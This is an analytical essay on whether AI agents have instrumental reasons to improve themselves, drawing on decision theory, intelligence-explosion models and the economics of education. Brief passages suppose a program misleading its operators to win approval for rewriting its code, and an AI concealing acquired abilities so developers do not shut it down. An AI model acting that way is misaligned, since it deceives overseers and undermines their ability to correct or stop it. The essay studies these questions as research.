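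$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. An action with one certain result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while one that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has half that. The more certain action is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and so more likely to be the best. In a choice between two certain actions and one with four equally likely results, Sia would pick the uncertain one about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. Gallow argues that this may count against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't know in advance what she will choose once she is smarter.

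Gallow then lets Sia make a series of choices. She might be "resolute", choosing a complete plan at the outset and sticking to it, or "sophisticated", predicting what she will want at each later stage and choosing now with that in mind. Suppose there are five prizes, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. The first prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so either kind of agent has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later, but he doesn't think this makes her likely to seek cognitive enhancement. He holds that if her desires are random, nobody should think she is more likely than not to do so.

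A fair objection is that none of these models contains an action that resembles self-improvement. In the single choice, Sia has no later chance to use a new ability. In the prize game, waiting keeps more options open but doesn't make her any better at getting what she wants. The equal odds between two plans also don't determine what she would do first. Suppose ten possible plans begin with ordinary work and ninety begin with an upgrade, and all are equally predictable. Any given upgrade plan is as likely to lose to a given work plan as to beat it, as Gallow proves, but the best of the hundred plans begins with an upgrade 90 per cent of the time. Gallow could answer that upgrade plans are less predictable, which counts against them, but his results don't show which effect is larger.

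The two sides also assume different kinds of goals. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself, since an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to take a break for anything else. This is reasonable, but his third condition is harder to accept because it implies that knowing Sia's attitude to one history would not help an observer predict her attitude to a nearly identical one. The robot on the track had similarly unrelated desires when its chance of improving first fell to 25 per cent. A robot that wanted to finish near a mark would value similar results similarly, which is closer to what people usually mean by having a goal.

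### Self-improvement as information

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence that includes self-improvement. On his account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. He treats cognitive self-improvement as a way to gain information, because a better mind can learn more from the evidence it already has.

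Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One of them starts a machine, but the agent cannot tell which, so the chance that the machine starts is 50 per cent whichever it presses. If the agent becomes able to work out which button starts the machine, it can set that chance anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. This improvement is equally useful whether the agent wants the machine on or off.

Tarsney considers agents whose utility functions are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and gives zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. If an improvement keeps every lottery (assignment of probabilities to outcomes) the agent could already choose and adds others, the agent is more likely to choose the improvement than to decline it. If the improvement also lets the agent shift the probabilities in any of its old lotteries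 slightly in any direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

The result is weaker when the new options contain only a relabelled copy of the old ones. Suppose one path gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second path lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The agent prefers the second path only if it likes Y better than X, which is as likely as not. Adding the last lottery doesn't change these odds, because an agent that likes X better than Y still prefers the first path.

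Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve tradeoffs. An upgrade that takes a week rules out any outcome the agent could have reached only during that week, so the lotteries available after the upgrade don't include all those available before it. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. He expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

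### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella normally promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin accepts that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals, but denies that anyone has shown that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. He examines accounts of promotion based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

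An action raises a goal's probability only in comparison with some alternative. Suppose a program has a 70 per cent chance of proving a theorem if it starts at once, 60 per cent if it rewrites itself first and none if it does nothing. Rewriting itself raises the probability of a proof compared with doing nothing but lowers it compared with starting at once. If the comparison is always with doing nothing, agents have reasons to do many things they will never do. If it is with the best alternative, a reason does predict what a rational agent would do, but then someone has to show that self-improvement beats the alternatives for most goals.

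Sharadin's argument addresses the pursuit of extreme resources, though he says it can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour. He allows that some actions could promote every agent's goals, such as pressing a magic button that immediately achieves one of the presser's goals. A self-improvement that required no resources, was safe and helped with every goal would come close to such a button, but few real improvements would.

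### Goals that weaken or remove the reason

As Sharadin notes, a single goal that gives no reason for self-improvement would not refute Bostrom, who never claimed that every goal gives such a reason. The exceptions matter more if developers can choose them. One kind is a goal with a near deadline. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Enhancing her own cognition would delay the delivery unless the upgrade saved more time than it took.

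Even a goal that is easy to satisfy can give an agent reason to improve itself. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which has made them. If it maximises expected utility, it still has reason to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, then to check again in case the first check was faulty. Bostrom points out that each check adds much less than the one before, but the agent would go on testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. His example concerns resources, but it also applies to self-improvement, because a more intelligent agent could design better tests.

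The example depends on the agent having nothing better to do. If another check would raise its confidence from 0.999999 to 0.9999995, the gain is worth half a millionth of a success, and even a very slight preference for saving electricity would outweigh it. The agent would also stop checking if it weren't a maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that "satisfices", which carries out any plan that passes a set threshold. Such an agent has no need to improve itself once it has an adequate plan. But they doubt that this would make it safe, because building a powerful new agent to pursue the goal would also pass the threshold, and satisficing gives the agent no reason to avoid that plan.

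An agent can also have a goal that only its present self can achieve. For example, a program's goal might be to find out how many theorems its current search routine can prove. A better routine would not help it achieve that goal. A faster processor might still help, depending on what the program counts as its present self.

Finally, an agent's goals might include deferring to people. Suppose a program has the goals of proving theorems and letting its operators decide on any changes to its code. Rewriting itself without permission would leave it worse off by its own goals, just as it would if those goals ruled out self-modification, but here it still has reason to propose the rewrite and wait for an answer. Thorstad makes a similar point about having several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because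 he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

The wording of such a goal matters a great deal. If the goal is only to get the operators to say yes, the program could achieve it by misleading them, and becoming more persuasive would help. If the goal is to do what the operators would choose if they understood the facts, misleading them would not help. The program would instead benefit from getting better at explaining things and at working out what they want, although it would need their permission for any change to its code.

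### The goals that training produces

Developers do not choose goals at random, and Thorstad thinks this undermines the inference that what holds for most possible goals holds for actual agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but given his upbringing and his ability to learn, he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that he prefers a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a capable agent with reasonably good training would likewise not have acceptable values merely by luck.

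*Instrumental Convergence*, from the book site If Anyone Builds It, holds that current methods can give a superintelligent AI a very wide variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. It holds that instrumental goals are easier to predict, just as nearly all drivers have to stop for fuel, whatever their destinations.

Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as more capable systems train in a wider range of environments. He also reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which he takes as evidence that language models understand more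 than simple agents like the key collector. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan in conversation, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do while pursuing a goal over many steps.

For self-improvement, it may not matter much whether training instils exactly the intended goal. An agent that collects keys has as much use for a better way of searching rooms as one that opens chests. It matters more whether the goal concerns results, leaves room for doing better and extends far enough into the future for an improvement to be useful. Developers often want systems that value similar results similarly and can work towards them over long periods. On the track, goals about finishing near a mark favoured improving first 85 per cent of the time, far more than random preferences over whole histories did. Trained systems could therefore have a reason to improve themselves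 more often than systems with random goals would.

Training can also make the pursuit of self-improvement less common. Developers could reward a system for finishing quickly, stopping when the result is good enough and asking before it changes its own code, though this training might not work reliably. Tarsney notes that the argument for catastrophic risk assumes developers would struggle to be confident, before deployment, that they had removed an unwanted default tendency. He is unsure whether this will be hard.

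## When an improvement is worth its cost

Suppose an agent makes 10 units of something each day and can spend ten days on an upgrade that makes it 20 per cent faster. It makes nothing during those ten days and 12 units a day afterwards. If it has 100 days in all, the upgrade is worthwhile, because the agent makes 1,080 units in the remaining 90 days, against 1,000 without the upgrade. If it has only 50 days, upgrading reduces its output from 500 units to 480. If it has 60 days, it makes 600 units either way.

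Self-improvement is an investment in this sense, much like a student's decision to give up wages for a course. If an upgrade takes $d$ days and raises output by a fraction $g$, an agent with $T$ days gains from it when $(T-d)(1+g) > T$, which rearranges to

$$T > d\left(1 + \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

The agent's starting speed cancels out, so it doesn't affect the break-even point. A ten-day upgrade is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 210 days when it adds 5 per cent to the agent's speed, 60 days when it adds 20 per cent, and 20 days when it doubles the speed. An upgrade that takes all the time the agent has is never worthwhile, however large the gain.

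An upgrade that might fail needs a longer horizon to be worthwhile. If it has only an even chance of working, and otherwise leaves the agent unchanged, the expected gain falls from 20 per cent to 10 and the break-even point rises from 60 days to 110. Impatience can rule out the upgrade even for an agent that will run forever. If each day's delay multiplies the value of a unit by $\gamma$, a number below 1, such an agent gains from upgrading only if $\gamma^{d}(1+g) > 1$. In the example, an agent that discounts by more than about 1.8 per cent a day will never upgrade. Bostrom includes a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology.

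The agent should compare an upgrade with other upgrades as well as with doing nothing. Suppose it has 55 days and could choose a smaller upgrade that takes two days and raises daily output by 5 per cent. It would make 550 units with no upgrade, 540 with the large one and 556.5 with the small one. Over a long enough horizon, the large upgrade would produce more than the small one.

### What it is worth to know more

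Some improvements help an agent choose better rather than work faster. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 50 units and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 100 units and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 40 units on average, so the agent takes the 50. If it could find out beforehand how the gamble would end, it would gamble only when it was going to win, and would average 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 units. The information raises its average from 50 to 70, so the agent should be willing to give up to 20 units for it.

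A less reliable source is worth less. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 10 units. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time provides some evidence but is worth nothing, because a favourable result raises the chance of winning only to 50 per cent, which makes the gamble no better than the sure 50. An agent can likewise become a better forecaster and gain nothing until its forecasts are good enough to change a decision.

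The British mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of it in the 1920s. The proof depends on the agent being able to ignore what it learns.

The theorem's assumptions often fail in practice. Information usually takes time or money to get, and getting it can ruin the thing being tested. Skyrms illustrates the second problem with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

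The agent must also be certain that it will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would be better off skipping the experiment. An agent that alters its own reasoning faces a similar risk in practice, because a faulty upgrade might damage its ability to weigh evidence.

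Skyrms shows that the theorem can hold even when the agent only thinks and receives no new evidence, provided that it trusts the process. Suppose a program's upgraded self might give some conjecture a 90 per cent chance of being true. To trust the upgrade, the program must now regard 90 per cent as the right figure if its upgraded self would give that figure. If it suspects the upgrade would make it overconfident, the proof no longer guarantees that the upgrade would do no harm.

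Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem fails even for agents who learn and choose perfectly. In one of his examples, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography after reading a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free, yet the reader is better off without it. Bostrom makes the related point that the usual models assume knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself.

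Schwarz also describes cases in which someone else predicts what the agent will do. In one, a man can look out of the window to check for rain before choosing between two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $2 in the white box if she expected him not to look, or $1 in the black box if she expected him to look. He thinks either prediction equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth $1 to him on average. If he looks, he will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which by his present estimate is worth only 50 cents. So he has reason not to look. This conclusion assumes causal decision theory, which treats the contents of the boxes as unaffected by whether he looks. The case is far-fetched for a person but less so for a program, because anyone with a copy of its code might be able to predict it very well.

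### Deciding how long to think

Thinking can improve a decision without any new evidence, as when a chess player works out the consequences of a position that is in full view. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own benefits and costs. Let $a_0$ be what the agent would do now, and $a_c$ what it would do after a computation $c$. The value of the computation is then

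$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[EU_c(a_c) - EU_c(a_0)\big] - \text{cost of delay}$$

where $EU_c$ is the agent's estimate of expected utility once the computation is finished. A computation that leaves the agent's choice unchanged has no benefit to set against the delay. Suppose the outcome of the gamble depends on a long calculation that the agent could do itself. Knowing the answer is worth 20 units, and each hour of delay costs 3. If the calculation takes five hours, the agent comes out 5 units ahead, and if it takes eight, it loses 4.

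Working out the value of a computation itself takes computation. The agent can learn exactly what a calculation would add only by carrying it out, and by then it no longer needs to decide whether to do so. It can make an estimate, but a careful estimate also takes time, so the agent would have to decide how long to spend on the estimate, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress with approximations that take little computation. One is to judge each step of thought as if the agent were going to act immediately after it.

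That shortcut can stop an agent too early. In the gamble, one test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, but two such tests with independent errors are together worth 2.4 units, because the chance of winning rises to 60 per cent if both predict a win. An agent that looks only one step ahead would see no benefit in the first test, so it would never reach the second.

Deciding whether to upgrade also takes time. With 61 days left, the agent gains 2 units from the ten-day upgrade but would lose 10 units by spending a day working out whether the upgrade is worthwhile. When the options are this close, the agent does better to pick either one immediately.

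### Bostrom's reasons to decline

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might turn down more intelligence or knowledge, and some of them can be included in the break-even calculation. One is that expert advice can make the upgrade less useful. Suppose the agent can consult an expert who immediately raises its output by 15 per cent, and that the upgrade would replace this help rather than add to it. The agent would then produce 11.5 units a day with the expert or 12 with the upgrade, so the ten-day upgrade would break even at 240 days instead of 60.

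Extra ability can also take storage and processing power to keep. If running the upgraded system uses 1.5 units a day, the net gain is 5 per cent and the break-even point is 210 days. Bostrom adds that the cost of technology in general includes learning to use it and fitting it in with what is already in place. When an agent rewrites part of itself, $d$ includes the days spent making the other parts work with the new one.

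An agent has reason to get rid of an ability that takes more resources to maintain than it brings in. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after settling in one place. It loses little by doing so, because it will never swim again and has few decisions left to make. But a robot that might have to move would have reason to keep its navigation software, since deleting it would save only a little storage and rebuilding it could take weeks.

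Strategic ignorance is harder to include in the calculation, because the harm comes from how other people respond to what the agent knows. If a courier doesn't know the combination of the safe he carries, and robbers know that he doesn't, they gain nothing by threatening him. Learning the combination would put him at greater risk even if it took no effort. Bostrom thinks such considerations often matter to people, who need others to trust their commitments and approve of what they know. They could matter to an AI system too, especially if its developers would shut it down if they discovered it had acquired certain abilities.

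### When one improvement makes the next cheaper

An upgrade that would reduce total output on its own can still be worth making if it helps with later upgrades. With 50 days left, the ten-day upgrade reduces the agent's total output by 20 units. But suppose the agent's new speed also applies to its work on upgrades, and the first upgrade produces tools that halve the work of a second. The second upgrade then takes just over four days and adds another 20 per cent to the agent's speed, so the agent finishes with 516 units, compared with 500 if it had made no upgrades.

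In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good considered how far such a series might go. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

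His conclusion depends on how quickly improvements get harder. In the table below, the agent has 100 days, the first upgrade takes ten days, and every upgrade makes the agent 20 per cent faster at all its work, including further upgrades.

| Work for each upgrade, compared with the last | Days for the first three upgrades | Best number of upgrades | Units made in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent more | 10, 12.5, 15.6 | 2 | 1,116 |
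| 20 per cent more | 10, 10, 10 | 4 or 5 | 1,244 |
| 10 per cent more | 10, 9.2, 8.4 | 13 | 2,003 |
| The same | 10, 8.3, 6.9 | No limit | No limit |

When the work grows by 50 per cent each time, it grows faster than the agent's speed, so progress slows down. When it grows by 20 per cent, it keeps pace with the agent's speed, and the agent can improve at a steady rate. When it grows by only 10 per cent, each upgrade is harder than the last but still takes less time, so progress accelerates. Progress can therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns, as long as the agent's ability to do the work grows faster than the difficulty. Even in the top row, where returns fall most sharply, the first two upgrades are worth making.

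The bottom row can't describe a real machine, because it fits an unlimited number of upgrades into the first 60 days, and the later ones would take less than a second each. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, is possible only if the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If testing an upgrade always took at least a day, the agent's speed could grow by no more than 20 per cent a day, which would still be extraordinarily fast. The paper also describes what it calls a neglected class of growth, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at any particular date.

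### Whether better ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume much faster growth than their evidence supports. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, and later catches take longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

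His closest comparison to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip capacity about every two years. The semiconductor industry kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

Thorstad also objects to projecting a short burst of growth far into the future. One of Bostrom's models has machine intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18. World population once seemed to be growing in a similar way, and a 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026. United Nations projections now show it levelling off at around 11 billion. Because growth like this is so rarely sustained, Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts it for AI needs very strong evidence.

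The examples are good evidence that research gets harder, but weaker evidence about what happens when the researcher also improves. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more work than the one before. Progress would have accelerated enormously if the researchers had become twice as fast with every doubling, but a chip with twice the capacity doesn't make its designers think twice as fast.

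It may not make an AI system twice as good at research either, and here Thorstad's argument is stronger. He questions what "intelligence" could mean in the claim that machines have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Bostrom inferred from a doubling time of 18 months that improvement becomes easier as systems become more powerful. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about the paper, Thorstad replies that better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder. The disagreement is largely about how much a measured gain in an AI system adds to its ability to produce the next gain.

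### The feedback loop in AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this condition self-sustaining acceleration. Their model uses elasticities. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, raising an input by 1 per cent raises the output by 0.5 per cent.

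In the model, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same level of ability with half the computing power. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ is the capability of the resulting AI systems. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones, and diminishing returns lower it. The second measures the feedback from AI itself, as better algorithms make systems more capable and those systems help find better algorithms. Progress slows if the total is below 1 (the top row of the table above), and growth is steady if it is exactly 1 (the second row).

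To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so tripling efficiency has taken about three times the effort. Their figures also imply that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise effort by at least about 15 per cent.

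The actual gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that present feedback loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration.

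They also expect the loop to strengthen, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over nearly two years could miss a change that recent. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

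The threshold for AI progress to accelerate by itself is much higher than the threshold for a single agent to benefit from improving itself. A gain of 9 per cent a point is too small for that acceleration, but a 9 per cent gain from ten days' work would be worthwhile for any agent with more than about 121 days available. Weak feedback limits how far and how fast self-improvement would go, but it has little effect on an agent's reason for making a particular upgrade.

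Several bottlenecks could keep the loop weak, or stop an acceleration after it starts. One is the computing power needed to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. If better thinking can't replace experiments, smarter AI researchers would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

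AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and no further. A process that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Limits like these would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

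A brief spurt of progress and a lasting acceleration could look the same at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later generations of systems. The paper points out that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, so the current speed of AI progress is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback.

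## Human education and training

The premises of Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply to people as well as machines. If the arguments are right, people who plan ahead should also invest in their own abilities, whatever their goals. Many people do, and philosophers and economists explained why long before anyone applied the argument to AI.

### Skills for purposes nobody knows yet

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man who has a useful talent but lives comfortably and would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant grants that humanity could survive if everyone lived this way, but argues that the man cannot rationally will such a world. According to Kant, a rational being necessarily wants his abilities developed because they serve him "for all sorts of possible purposes."

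That reason resembles Bostrom's, but Kant concludes that the man has a duty to develop his talents, whereas Bostrom claims only that becoming more capable would usually help an agent achieve its own goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant's argument is also too demanding, since nobody has time to develop every talent, and failing to do what one rationally wills isn't always immoral. The entry reconstructs the argument from the premise that everyone wants to be happy. Happiness depends on developed talents, including other people's, since nobody can play the piano unless someone has built one. So nobody who wants to be happy can will a world in which all talents go to waste. As a purely instrumental argument, this gives Kant's idle man little reason to study, because he may need few skills of his own if he can pay for other people's.

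Kant comes closer to instrumental convergence in an earlier passage of the same book. He observes that parents can't know what aims their children will have as adults, so they have them taught many things that could serve all sorts of aims. Skill can serve good or bad purposes, just as a doctor's prescription for a cure and a poisoner's recipe for a murder can each serve its purpose perfectly. Kant complains that parents worry so much about skills that they commonly neglect to teach their children which aims are worth having. He also doubts that knowledge reliably makes people happier, since it may only make them more aware of evils they can't avoid.

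In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own plans of life. They would still want what he calls primary goods, which are normally useful whatever a person's plan is. Rights, opportunities, income and wealth are primary goods that society distributes. Health, intelligence and imagination are natural primary goods, which society influences but controls less directly.

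Rawls's list supports the idea that intelligence is useful for many human purposes. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because human purposes have so much in common. Bostrom similarly argues that the minds of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, which seem vastly different, are very alike compared with the full range of possible minds.

### Education as an investment

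A student who stays in education gives up wages now in the hope of earning more later. Gary Becker developed the economic theory of this choice in *Human Capital* (1964), which treats skills as capital that people build. He distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. A firm that paid for general training could lose the worker to a rival, so Becker expected workers to pay for it themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn. General training is the closer parallel to a convergent instrumental goal because it stays useful when the worker's plans change.

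Yoram Ben-Porath worked out how the investment should change with age in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967). In his model, people divide their time between earning and learning. For someone who will retire at age $T$, an extra unit of skill at age $t$ is worth

$$P(t) = \frac{a}{r+\delta}\left[1 - e^{-(r+\delta)(T-t)}\right]$$

where $a$ is what the unit earns each year, $r$ is the interest rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which skills fade or go out of date. Suppose a skill adds $1,000 to a worker's annual pay, and $r$ and $\delta$ add up to 5 per cent.

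| Years until retirement | What the skill is worth |
|---|---|
| 45 | $17,900 |
| 20 | $12,600 |
| 5 | $4,400 |
| 1 | $980 |

Learning is therefore worth most to the young. Early in life, it can be worth spending all one's time learning, which is how the model explains full-time schooling. Later, people mix work with some learning, and near retirement they learn very little. The model also assumes that skill improves learning and earning to the same degree. A skilled worker learns more from an hour of study but gives up more pay for it. Once she is working, the two effects cancel, much as an agent's starting speed canceled out of the break-even condition for an upgrade.

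The benefit of learning can also shrink long before a career ends. Bostrom notes that academics sometimes see something like the sea squirt's behaviour in colleagues who get tenure.

A study of Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that greatly shortens life, supports the prediction of Ben-Porath's model about time horizons. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started out with the same risk of having the disease. Those who learned that they had a shorter life ahead completed less education and less job training, though early symptoms might account for part of the difference.

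### What a year of schooling returns

Jacob Mincer gave economists their standard way of measuring the return in *Schooling, Experience, and Earnings* (1974). His equation relates a worker's earnings $w$ to years of schooling $S$ and years of work experience $X$:

$$\ln w = \alpha + \rho S + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 X^2$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is roughly the proportion by which earnings rise with each year of schooling. Using the 1959 earnings of white American men outside farming, Mincer estimated it at about 11 per cent. He found that $\beta_2$ was negative, so earnings grow quickly early in a career and then level off, as one would expect if people learn less on the job as they get older.

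Psacharopoulos and Patrinos (2018), in *Returns to Investment in Education*, reviewed 1,120 estimates from 139 countries and found an average return of about 9 per cent a year. But people who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway, because they were more able or had richer parents. Many economists therefore study laws that raised the school-leaving age, which kept pupils in school who would otherwise have left. Clark and Nielsen (2024) reviewed these studies in *The Returns to Education* and found an average return of about 8 per cent. They also found signs that studies showing no gain often go unpublished, and after correcting for this they put the return at between 0 and 3 per cent. Their estimate mainly concerns pupils who would have left school early, so students who choose to stay on may gain more.

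Robert Jensen's *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010) tested more directly whether people study in order to earn more, which a high return to schooling would not show by itself. Boys in their eighth year of school in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more they could earn by finishing secondary school. Jensen gave pupils at randomly chosen schools the measured figures. Over the next four years, those pupils completed between 0.20 and 0.35 more years of schooling on average than pupils at the other schools. The information changed what the boys believed about the benefits of school, and they responded as an agent with an instrumental reason would. Because the benefits already existed before Jensen described them, the result also shows that whether an agent pursues an improvement depends heavily on recognising that it would help.

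### Whether schooling creates ability or advertises it

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that schooling could raise a person's wages without teaching anything. Suppose less able workers produce 1 unit and more able workers produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A degree takes effort equivalent to 1.5 units for the less able and 0.75 for the more able. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, the more able net 1.25 with a degree and 1 without, so they enrol. The less able would net only 0.5 with a degree, so they don't. Employers then find that graduates are more productive, even though the degree didn't raise anyone's productivity.

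The more able workers in this example have an instrumental reason to get a degree, but they aren't improving themselves. To the extent that Spence is right, wage returns overstate how much people gain from becoming more capable. This problem doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which can't win more games just by looking like a better player.

One way to separate the two effects is to compare people who have nearly the same skills but different qualifications. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell did this in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014), using American students who narrowly passed or failed the exams required for a diploma. They found little difference in later earnings, which suggests that the diploma itself has little value as a signal. Employers may still treat other parts of a person's education as signals.

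*Signaling and Employer Learning With Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) uses changes in Norwegian school-leaving laws to separate schooling's effect on productivity from its value as a signal to employers. Employers may rely on qualifications when they hire someone, but they learn over time how productive the person is. The effect of schooling on experienced workers' wages should therefore mostly reflect real productivity. The paper estimates that a year of schooling raises productivity by 5 per cent, while the worker's own return is 7.2 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the return comes from greater productivity and 30 per cent from signalling.

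### General ability or particular skills

Cognitive tests measure improvement more directly than wages do. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. It included only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of more intelligent children to stay in school longer.

| Method | IQ points per extra year of schooling | After correcting for publication bias |
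|---|---|---|
| Take earlier test scores into account | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Use changes in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Compare children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

One of the studies used a Norwegian reform of the 1960s that added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places. Young men took tests when they entered military service, and the study estimated from their scores that each additional year of schooling raised IQ by about 3.7 points.

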